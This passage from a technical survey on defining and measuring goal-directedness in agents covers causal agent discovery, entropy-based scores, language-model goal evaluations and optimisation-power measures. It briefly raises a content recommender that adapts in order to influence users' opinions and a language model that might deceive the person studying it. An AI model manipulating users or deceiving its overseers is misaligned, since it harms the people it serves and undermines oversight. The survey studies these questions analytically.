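
*Discovering Agents* proves that this procedure recovers the true structure under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. A mouse that learns slowly might fail to adapt and be mistaken for an object like a rock. The procedure can also miss an agent when each of two agents affects only the other's payoff. It may classify one agent's decision as an ordinary event, because that decision has no direct effect on what the agent wants.

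The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. An experimenter who leaves out the cheese will conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right. The choice of variables can even change how many agents the method finds. In a common design for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, an "actor" chooses actions using reward predictions from a "critic". A detailed model of this system shows two agents with different goals, and a coarser model shows one.

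Some of the results are unexpected. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, the process that trains a program by reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer adapts. AlphaGo's policy network would presumably not count as an agent for this reason, although it is the clearest example of one that Orseau and colleagues give.

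The method can also expose goals that a designer has overlooked. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. The recommender seemed to have no reason to change anyone's opinions, since it would not be rewarded for actual clicks. But if its designers trained the click model on records of past users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the records, then the click model, and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting to the way it influences people, which is the sign of an agent trying to influence them.

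Compression and experiment are easier to combine than the objections suggest. Suppose the experimenter runs the mouse ten times in each of the four combinations of high and low $p$ and $q$, and it always makes the better choice. A device description now needs a separate response for each combination, so it gives the forty choices a probability of $(1/11)^4$, or 1 in 14,641. A description based on the goal of getting the cheese still gives them 1 in 41. The odds are therefore about 357 to 1 in favour of an agent, whereas they would be even after forty choices in one unchanging set-up. The experiment provides the behaviour that was missing, and the test of Orseau and colleagues can then distinguish an agent from a device.

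### How much a goal helps to predict

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to score how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes or no. Two of them had also worked on *Discovering Agents*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises that earlier method for relying on mechanism variables without defining what makes something a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse and cheese example with or without these variables, and the earlier method finds an agent only in the version that has them.

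Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the answer to a simple question. How much better does "it is pursuing $U$" predict a system's decisions than uniform guessing does? To answer it, one first has to know what behaviour the goal predicts. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, because an agent can pursue a goal and make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, this policy chooses action $d$ with probability

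$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

The number $\beta$ represents competence. At zero the policy is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best action. For a series of decisions, the value of an action also includes what the agent expects to gain later if it keeps choosing in the same noisy way.

The score is the average advantage over uniform guessing, with $\beta$ set to whatever value predicts the system best. If the system's real policy is $\pi$ and it has $n$ actions to choose from at each step, the score is

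$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \ln \pi_\beta(d_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n} \right) \right]$$

In the example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, because $e^\beta$ is then 2, $e^{-\beta}$ is 0.5, and $2/(2 + 0.5)$ is 0.8. The goal predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of

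$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

and uniform guessing manages $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

Choosing the best $\beta$ also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utility function, which is arbitrary. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling every utility would raise the average log probability for a mouse that always reaches the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the preferences are the same. When $\beta$ is free, its best value halves and the score doesn't change.

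Because $\beta$ can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a system could be given a negative score, but they keep the simpler version. This makes sense if the score measures how likely it is that the behaviour is related to the cheese.

When a system's utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the one that gives the highest score. This search must be restricted, because if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy maximises some rigged function $U_\pi$. They therefore let the utility function depend only on other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They also mention an alternative, which is to penalise complicated utility functions, as Kosoy's definition does.

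### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top-row squares between them are a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square upward. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

One experiment made the goal easier by extending it to two, three or four squares. For each version, the researchers scored the best policy in nats, once for the real goal and once for whichever utility function a small neural network could find.

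| Squares in the goal | Real goal | Best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real goal falls at first, because doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying when many policies would do well. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a steady decrease, but the score rises slightly from three squares to four. The score for the best goal found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so assuming it wants those squares predicts its route better than assuming the goal it actually had.

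With a single square, the search found a goal that scored lower than the real one. If the network could represent the real goal, a complete search would have found a goal that scored at least as high. Because the search can miss the best goal, the method gives only a lower bound on how goal-directed a system is.

In another experiment, the agent followed a good policy but sometimes acted at random. When it did so 10 per cent of the time, the real goal scored 2.4 nats and the best goal found scored 26.1. At 50 per cent the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 80 per cent they were close to zero. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly large for so little noise, probably because the measure assumes a different pattern of mistakes. An agent with a moderate $\beta$ makes minor mistakes often and disastrous ones rarely, but this agent was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.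 The score therefore depends on how the agent is assumed to make mistakes as well as on the goal.

These numbers leave out the length of the goal's description, so they don't yet measure compression. The real goal takes only a line or two to state, but the network that represents the inferred goal has 256 hidden units and therefore at least 500 adjustable numbers. Writing those out would take many times more than the roughly 35 nats saved. There is a net saving only if someone can restate the inferred goal briefly, for example as "reach the nearest goal squares".

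MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so records of behaviour aren't sufficient, and the computation may be infeasible for large systems. A system may also pursue something the researcher didn't think to measure, in which case a low score means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence. And the score covers only the situations the system meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move could reach different parts of the grid and get very different scores.

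They also proved that if everything a system does to next week's outcome passes through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow, with the best utility function, is at least as high as its score for next week. An observer who can't wait a week can therefore test for tomorrow's state instead, but he can't tell from a high score whether that state is what the system ultimately wants. An experimenter could find out by breaking the link between tomorrow's state and next week's outcome, as the earlier experimenter did with position and cheese.

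### Trying and being able

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time may be only mildly interested. It may also want the cheese as much as any mouse could and have a poor sense of smell. The score is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, raised this problem with earlier measures, including the one that Everitt had worked on with MacDermott. They proposed comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities:

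$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full capability} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one experiment, language models had to build towers from a set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm. Suppose a model measures accurately enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers that average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

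To estimate each model's full capability, Everitt and colleagues gave it the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of their own capabilities. Models that could measure a block carefully when that was the whole task often took too few measurements when measuring was a step towards building a tower. Telling the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

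This measures effort better than a prediction score does, but it has a narrower use. The researcher has to know the goal in advance and be able to split the task into parts. Combining those parts may also be a separate skill, and a model that lacked it would look unmotivated. Everitt and colleagues found that their score differed from the decline in performance that comes with longer prompts, which rules out one version of this worry. The formula also includes no rival description, so it can't show that a system is better described as an agent than as something else.

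### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wants it may behave like one that doesn't. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their score is zero whenever a system can't affect the utility being tested. Zero seems right if the score measures evidence about what a system wants, because we can't tell what the mouse wants from its movements in these mazes.

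The objection about precision is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or simply to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same movements and get the same score. A maze with cheese and a yellow sponge can separate two of them, but there are always further distinctions to draw. Under the compression view, the best goal is the one that is shortest to state. This is only a partial answer because which goal is shortest can depend on the observer's language.

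Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can see each other move. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Predicting either mouse from its goal now requires a model of what that mouse thinks the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially, as it does for interactive POMDPs. The published tests avoid this problem by placing each agent in a world with no other agents.

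They conclude that the scores describe how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their definition of agency relative in their paper's subtitle. But how well a model fits a system can still be a matter of fact. Once an observer has fixed the goals, the devices and the prior, the observer's opinion doesn't affect whether the triangle's path takes 11 nats or 18.

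Looking inside a system may not remove the need to choose how to describe it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable trace, though they accept that the failure may instead be due to the classifier.

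Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by examining a single network's activity while it worked. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

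The researchers then varied whether picking up a key helped the model reach the goal. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In another set, they removed the door, so the key was useless, and the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. By the standard of *Discovering Agents*, this is strong evidence that the model had been collecting the key in order to reach the goal. It also shows that a network, unlike the frozen policies that *Discovering Agents* describes, can adapt without further training if the change appears in its prompt.

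The adaptation was incomplete, however. In the grids without a door, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves were towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs in these grids, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids with no key. An observer who considered only the goal square would treat these moves towards the key as noise, but one who added it to the list of possible goals, as Orseau and colleagues added the balloons, might infer that the key was sometimes the model's goal.

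We also can't tell from behaviour alone whether a move is wrong or is sensible given a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The map was coarse, but it showed roughly where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. So some moves that look like mistakes on the real grid may be reasonable on the model's map.

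## Measuring optimisation from a preference ordering

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) set out a measure that uses a ranking of outcomes and the probability of each outcome by default. It scores only the result, not the behaviour that led to it. Unlike the later score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, it doesn't require a utility function or a model of how the system makes mistakes.

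### How small a target was hit

Someone ranks eight kinds of flat and ends up in the second best. If all eight are equally common and she had picked one at random, she would have done at least this well with probability 2/8. Her optimisation power is minus the logarithm of that probability, or 2 bits. In general,

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

where $p$ is the default distribution, meaning the probabilities the outcomes would have if nobody were optimising, and the sum covers every outcome that ranks at least as high as $x$. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. An outcome in the top millionth is worth 20 bits, which is roughly what someone would achieve by drawing a million outcomes at random and keeping the best.

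Yudkowsky counted outcomes, or integrated over some measure of them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the default probabilities even when there are few enough outcomes to count. If the two best kinds of flat make up only 1/32 of those on the market, getting the second best counts as 5 bits of optimisation instead of 2. How much she likes each flat doesn't affect the result as long as the ranking stays the same.

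A high score doesn't prove that anyone was optimising. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer was an early version of the compression view. If you tell me what a mind wants and how powerful it is, that should shorten my description of what happens by more than the length of your message. Naming a random-looking sequence as the goal takes about 30 bits, so it doesn't shorten the description overall. Naming thirty heads as the goal takes only a few bits, but "the coin always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't mention wanting. He thought goals give the better description when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome, as with Mrs Gardner's guests.

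A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the measure to p-values, which also give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If we know that any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though the probability of doing that well by default is only 1 in 1,024. To weigh the evidence, we would have to compare the probability of the actual outcome if there were an optimiser with its probability if there were none, and optimisation power supplies only part of this comparison.

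Yudkowsky also gave a physical reason to expect optimisers to have orderly preferences. If a switch will save or destroy the world, and you don't know which way it is set, forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty. By the second law of thermodynamics, you must release at least as much entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. You benefit overall only because you care about the switch and not about the photon. A creature with completely disordered preferences would also care about every detail of the waste heat, so it could never make a net gain. If he is right, anything that optimises successfully ignores most of the world, and a description of its preferences can leave most of the world out.

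### The default distribution

The measure is only as good as the default distribution, and several commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding this distribution was the hard part. One imagined two buttons, the first of which produces the best possible world and the second a taco. Pressing the first shows enormously more optimisation power, even though both are equally easy to press. A default distribution that took account of the buttons would correct this, just as it could reflect that tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. But then most of the work is deciding how hard each outcome is to reach, which the measure was supposed to determine.

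Another commenter objected that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understands an optimiser completely is never surprised by what it achieves, so for her it would not count as one. The reply was that the score measures how surprising the result would have been without an optimiser, which the observer can work out even if she is certain there is one.

This reply is right, but the calculation it requires can be awkward. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. As a baseline, you might imagine that she turns at random at each junction. But you actually expect her to reach the airport whichever way she turns now. To get the baseline, you have to forget that she is a competent driver and keep everything else you believe, including that the roads exist and that the car responds to the wheel. It isn't always clear which beliefs to forget.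 If she chose the car because it suits the route, for example, you might not know whether the baseline should include it.

The measure also ignores effort. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that it doesn't count attempts, so a program that tries every possibility can get the highest score. Climbing to the top of a single smooth hill can also score the same as finding the highest of a thousand peaks. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he was not trying to describe how hard a space is to search.

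The total also doesn't show whether an optimiser is more capable or has just done more tasks. A robot that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely positions achieves 3 bits. If it solves two separate puzzles, the total is 6 bits, but the robot hasn't become any better at puzzles. Dividing the total by the number of puzzles gives a sensible figure for the robot, but only when the attempts are alike. Yudkowsky made a related point about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers put in the effort once, whereas the machine has to search again in every game.

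### When two agents succeed together

Since the measure is a logarithm of a probability, ideas from information theory can be applied to it. One is mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A reader proposed a version of mutual information for orderings in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*.

Ann gets outcome $x$ and Bob gets outcome $y$, and each has a ranking. One joint outcome ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as good for both of them. The shared term compares the default probability that both do at least this well with what it would be if their outcomes were independent:

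$$S(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(X \succeq x \text{ and } Y \succeq y)}{P(X \succeq x)\,P(Y \succeq y)}$$

It follows that their joint optimisation power is the sum of their separate powers minus the shared term:

$$OP(x,y) = OP(x) + OP(y) - S(x,y)$$

Suppose two agents each have four equally likely outcomes and each reaches its best one, which counts as 2 bits of optimisation per agent. If the outcomes are independent by default, both agents would reach their best with probability 1/16, so the joint result counts as 4 bits and the shared term is 0. If the outcomes always coincide, that probability is 1/4, so the joint result counts as only 2 bits and the shared term is 2 bits.

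The table adds a conflict, in which Ann's best outcome always comes with Bob's worst, her second best with his third best, and so on.

| Default relation and result | Ann | Bob | Shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, both get their best | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always the same, both get their best | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always opposed, Ann gets her second best | 1 | 0.42 | −0.58 | 2 |

In the conflict, the shared term is negative because doing well together is harder than the two separate scores suggest. The commenter's own formula averages the shared term over all joint outcomes, weighted by their default probabilities. For outcomes that always coincide, this average is 0.85 bits, because the best outcome comes up only a quarter of the time and the term is smaller for the others.

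The shared term prevents double counting. If one lever sets both outcomes, pulling it hits a single one-in-four target, but adding the separate scores would credit the pair with hitting a one-in-sixteen target. The term depends only on the ranks Ann and Bob reached and the default distribution, so it can't show who did what. If Ann pulled the lever while Bob was asleep, Bob would still score 2 bits. If the outcomes are independent, two people who never met score the same 4 bits as a close team.

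Outcomes can be dependent even when the shared term is 0. In matching pennies, one player's win is always the other's loss, so each outcome completely determines the other. With fair tosses as the default, a win for Ann is worth 1 bit to her and 0 to Bob. The joint result is also worth 1 bit, so the shared term is 0.

To measure what two agents gain by working together, we could use what would happen if each acted alone as the default. The joint score would then measure how unlikely their success would have been without coordination. But this requires a model of the policy each agent would follow alone, which their preference orderings don't contain.

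### From outcomes to gambles

An action usually has several possible outcomes, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores the action by averaging the optimisation power of those outcomes. For example, a plan with an even chance of getting the best or the second-best flat scores 2.5 bits.

Someone who picks a flat at random is not optimising, but she scores 1.09 bits on average because the formula never gives a negative number. The commenter who proposed the shared term also suggested a correction, which is to subtract the average score of the results measured against their own distribution. For the random picker, both averages are 1.09, so her corrected score is 0. Someone who always gets the best flat still scores 3 bits, but someone who always gets the worst flat scores 0, the same as the random picker.

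Averaging the bits can also favour the wrong action. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2, but it scores 0.79 bits. Averaging treats the bits as utilities, so the outcomes count as 0, 0.58 and 1.58. The best outcome counts for nearly three times as much as the middle one because it is harder to reach by chance, although its utility is only a third higher. The preference ordering doesn't include preferences between gambles, so the sizes of these scores come from the default distribution, which is unrelated to what the agent wants.

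*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried using utilities instead of only a preference ordering. It measured each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome's, then calculated the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of this fraction. As it should, the score stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them.

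The formula was meant to give a higher score for reaching the second best of three outcomes when it is nearly as good as the best, but the second best always scores 0. This is because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the other two always supply all of it.

The post itself rejected the formula because it depends too heavily on the worst outcome. Adding a terrible outcome that can never happen changes the scores of all the others. The post claimed that this could make a score arbitrarily low, but in the example above, adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. The objection holds either way, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

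### Six requirements and what they leave

A sequel to the post stated what a good measure should do. It treats the measure as a function of the default distribution, the distribution after an action, and the utility function, and lists six formal requirements:

- Continuity. Tiny changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Scaling. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
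- Translation. Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- Zero. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores 0.
- Monotonicity. An action with a higher expected utility scores higher.
- Linearity. A random choice between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

An informal seventh requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. Expected utility already exists, so a new measure should offer something that expected utility doesn't.

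The sequel proves that a measure meets the first six requirements only if it is expected utility on some chosen scale, with zero set at the default. Linearity means an action's score is the average of numbers assigned to the outcomes. Monotonicity means these averages rank gambles in the same order as expected utility. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the numbers must then be the original utilities, up to a change of scale and a constant, and the zero requirement fixes the constant. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, so an action whose gain is a quarter of that difference scores 0.25.

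The first six requirements are therefore compatible, but they conflict with the seventh, which is not stated precisely. A clever choice of scale might still be interesting. The sequel presents the result as moderately strong evidence that a useful measure must give up at least one of the six.

| Proposal | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Average optimisation power from an ordering | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
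| Share of default utility above the worst outcome | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Gain in expected utility divided by its default size | Translation |
| Least disturbance that would do as well | Linearity |

The third proposal adapts an idea Alex Altair put forward in 2012. It fails because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. If an action raises expected utility from 1 to 2, it scores 1. If we add 9 to every utility, the same action raises expected utility from 10 to 11 and scores 0.1.

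Scott Garrabrant's proposal, the last in the table, is the most promising. It measures how far an action moves the world from its default distribution $p$, then gives credit only for the smallest move that would have done as much good:

$$OP = \min_{p'} D(p \,\|\, p')$$

The minimum is over distributions $p'$ whose expected utility is at least as high as the action achieved, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how much two distributions differ. Someone who disrupts a whole city to find a slightly better flat gets credit only for the slightly better flat. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest divergence needed to restore expected utility to its earlier level.

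Suppose a team has an even chance of winning by default, and an action raises this to 90 per cent. The action scores 0.74 bits. If the team tosses a coin to decide whether to take the action, its chance of winning is 70 per cent and the score is 0.13 bits, well below 0.37, the average of the scores for not acting (0) and acting (0.74). Because the score isn't linear, we can score an action but can't divide the score among the outcomes it might lead to.

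In the form given here, an action that made victory certain would score infinitely many bits. If we reversed the order of $p$ and $p'$ in the divergence, it would score 1 bit, the same as in Yudkowsky's measure.

Four of these six requirements concern expected utility or the scale of utilities, so someone who cares only about orderings could set them aside. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took this position. He kept "agent" for systems that need a utility function to choose between gambles, and used "optimisation" for anything that moves up an ordering. Natural selection is optimisation in this sense, since it keeps some random mutations and loses others without weighing risks.

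An ordering alone supports few comparisons. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that it can show whether a sequence of states is rising, but usually not which of two sequences is rising more strongly. For that we also need probabilities or utilities. Comparisons over time are also difficult. If one heating system reaches the perfect temperature for an hour and then fails, while another keeps the house slightly too cool all winter, a ranking of temperatures doesn't settle which did better. We can compare their best moments, worst moments or medians, but these give different answers, and we have no way to average ranks.

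Measuring optimisation from a preference ordering can also include too much. Two gases in a container mix until they are evenly spread, so they move steadily up an ordering that ranks mixed states above separate ones. The ordering is easy to state and the gases follow it reliably, but few people would say the gases want to mix.

### Charging for the goal

Vanessa Kosoy defines goal-directedness by subtracting the length of the goal from a measure of how hard it is to do as well. In *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, a survey of her research programme, she asks whether we can interpret a policy $\pi$ as maximising some utility function $U$ under some prior beliefs $\zeta$. Writing $K$ for description length, the score is

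$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,\zeta} \Bigl[\, \min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U, \zeta) \Bigr]$$

where the minimum covers every policy $\pi'$ that achieves at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ under those beliefs. A policy counts as goal-directed if, for some utility function and prior, every policy that does as well is more complex than the utility function and prior together. If 500 bits are enough to specify the rules of a game, the aim of winning and the player's prior, and no program shorter than 20,000 bits plays as well as she does, her policy scores at least 19,500.

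The definition blocks the trick behind the rigged function $U_\pi$. Because $U_\pi$ has the policy built into it, $K(U_\pi)$ is about as large as $K(\pi)$. The minimum can't be larger than $K(\pi)$, since $\pi$ is itself one of the policies that do as well as $\pi$. The difference is therefore about zero or less. Hiding the policy in the prior, for example as a belief that any other behaviour leads to disaster, fails for the same reason. To score 1,000 bits, a policy needs a goal and a prior that are together at least 1,000 bits shorter than the policy.

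The first half of the formula is close to Yudkowsky's measure, with policies in place of outcomes. Suppose the default is to pick a policy by choosing a program at random, where a program of length $\ell$ has probability of about $2^{-\ell}$. The chance of doing as well as $\pi$ then comes mainly from the shortest program that does so, and minus the logarithm of that chance is roughly the program's length. Kosoy lists a variant of her measure in this form, but it is an open problem whether the variant always agrees with the original up to a constant. On this reading, her definition is optimisation power minus the description length of what the optimiser wants and believes.

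$K(\pi')$ is the length of a program that can actually produce the policy's actions, so a description like "the best policy for $U$ given $\zeta$" is not enough. If it were, no policy would score more than a few bits, because that description is only slightly longer than $U$ and $\zeta$. Kosoy's priors, like AIXI's, cover every computable environment, and in general programs can only approximate the best action under such a prior. If no program does as well as $\pi$, the score is infinite.

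A commenter on Kosoy's survey argued that good approximations of the best policy might have short programs. A general procedure could approximate the best policy more closely as some number $n$ increases, and an enormous $n$ can have a very short description, such as a tower of exponents. The complete program would then contain the utility function, the general procedure and a few bits for $n$, so a policy that pursues its goal extremely well could get a low score. The commenter said this was not a proof. Kosoy agreed the point was important and said it was why she regarded this version as a toy model.

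Her solution is to count computation as well as length when measuring a program's complexity. An earlier version of the definition also counts the memory a program uses and the logarithm of its running time. Searching through a million possibilities then adds about 20 bits, the same as storing a 20-bit answer. A short program that reaches its results by an astronomically long search is no longer simple, so it can't show that the policy was easy to match. This also suits embedded agents, because every step of their reasoning uses resources.

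Even with a known prior, the definition may not identify a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two utility functions, the functions must be the same apart from local changes of scale. A reader asked about changing a utility function slightly in situations the agent never reaches, such as a strange position in go that no good player would allow. Kosoy accepted that this refuted the conjecture as stated, although a modified version might still be true. For systems with a low score, she expects no stable answer, since there is "no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock".

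Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because description length is uncomputable and the formula ranges over all policies. The formula is still the clearest statement of the compression view for policies, because it specifies what the goal has to be shorter than and by how much.

### Short functions that are not goals

We can sometimes predict a system perfectly by minimising a short function, even though the function doesn't describe anything the system wants. For example, a hanging chain settles into the curve with the lowest potential energy. That principle takes one line to state and gives the exact shape of every chain. Kosoy's definition handles this case well, because a formula for the curve is also short, and the difference in length between it and the energy function is small.

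Language models are a harder case. There may be a reasonably concise energy function of a network's weights and activations such that minimising it reproduces each step of the network's computation. This function would have the form of a utility function and compress the network's behaviour. But it might reveal nothing about what the characters the model plays are trying to achieve, or what the model will do over a longer period, including whether it would deceive the person studying it.

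How serious this objection is for Kosoy's definition depends on how short the energy function is. If the function is about as long as the weights, it has no advantage over the policy and scores about zero, like $U_\pi$. The objection works only if the function is much shorter than any program that does as well as the policy. Its supporters expect such functions to exist but haven't produced one.

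One proposed restriction is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the environment, not on the agent's own behaviour. This rules out energy functions over a network's activations, as well as the simplest rigged functions. Another is to require the utility function and prior to be short, which Kosoy's score already rewards. The first restriction is more effective against this objection, but it requires a boundary between agent and environment, which an embedded agent doesn't automatically have. It may also exclude real goals, such as keeping one's promises or staying calm, which concern a person's own conduct and state of mind.

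Another response is that describing agents by their goals is useful to us because of the concepts we already have. People predict one another by thinking about money, prestige and affection. Someone with a compact mathematical theory that predicted every movement from brain activity might stop using those concepts. This fits Dennett's view that more than one pattern can be real, but the shortest description then needn't mention wants. Proponents of the compression view therefore have to specify which descriptions count as describing goals before they compare lengths.

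### Making the world shorter to describe

In 2021, John Wentworth found a different connection between utility and description length. In his result, the world becomes shorter to describe, rather than the agent.

Since an efficient code gives probable states short descriptions, he turns utilities into probabilities. Given a utility function $u$ over a finite set of states, he chooses a distribution $q$ that makes states with higher utility more probable:

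$$q(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

In the matching code, describing a state $x$ takes $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits, which is a constant minus $u(x)$. Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of a description of the world in this code.

Suppose a builder assigns a utility of 10 to a finished house, 5 to a half-built one and 0 to a pile of timber. In her code, the finished house takes 0.05 bits to describe, the half-built house 5.05 and the pile 10.05. As she builds, the description of the site gets shorter.

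The expected length is also the sum of two terms. One is the entropy of the world, which is lower when the result is more predictable. The other is the divergence between what actually happens and $q$, which is lower when the world is closer to what the builder's code assumes. Wentworth therefore suggested thinking of an agent as trying to make the world fit a particular model.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considered using the bits saved as a measure of optimisation, but rejected the idea because these bits are just units of utility. If we double the builder's utilities, building the house saves 20 bits instead of 10, even though her preferences are the same.

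The equivalence also holds for every utility function, including the rigged $U_\pi$. The twitching robot minimises the description length of its own history in a code designed for twitching. So the result can't separate agents from other systems, which is what the compression view is meant to do.

The difference between the two kinds of shortness is clearest with an agent that wants one particular random string of a million binary digits. When it succeeds, the string may take less than one bit to describe in the agent's own code. But an observer without that code must first specify it, which takes about a million bits, as many as writing out the string. If the agent wanted a million zeros instead, a few bits would specify the goal.

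## Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

Kosoy's definition identifies a goal that a policy pursues well. But people often pursue their goals badly, so an observer has to infer from a person's policy both what she wants and how she chooses actions to get it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't separate the two using behaviour alone. They also argued that preferring short explanations doesn't help, which is a problem for inferring an agent's preferences from its shortest description.

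### Any reward fits any policy

In their set-up, a reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner $p$ is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, whether well or badly, so it contains all of the person's skill, haste and bias. The observer already knows her whole policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer would add nothing. An explanation of the policy is any pair $(p, R)$ for which

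$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So without assumptions about the planner, a policy does not rule out any reward function.

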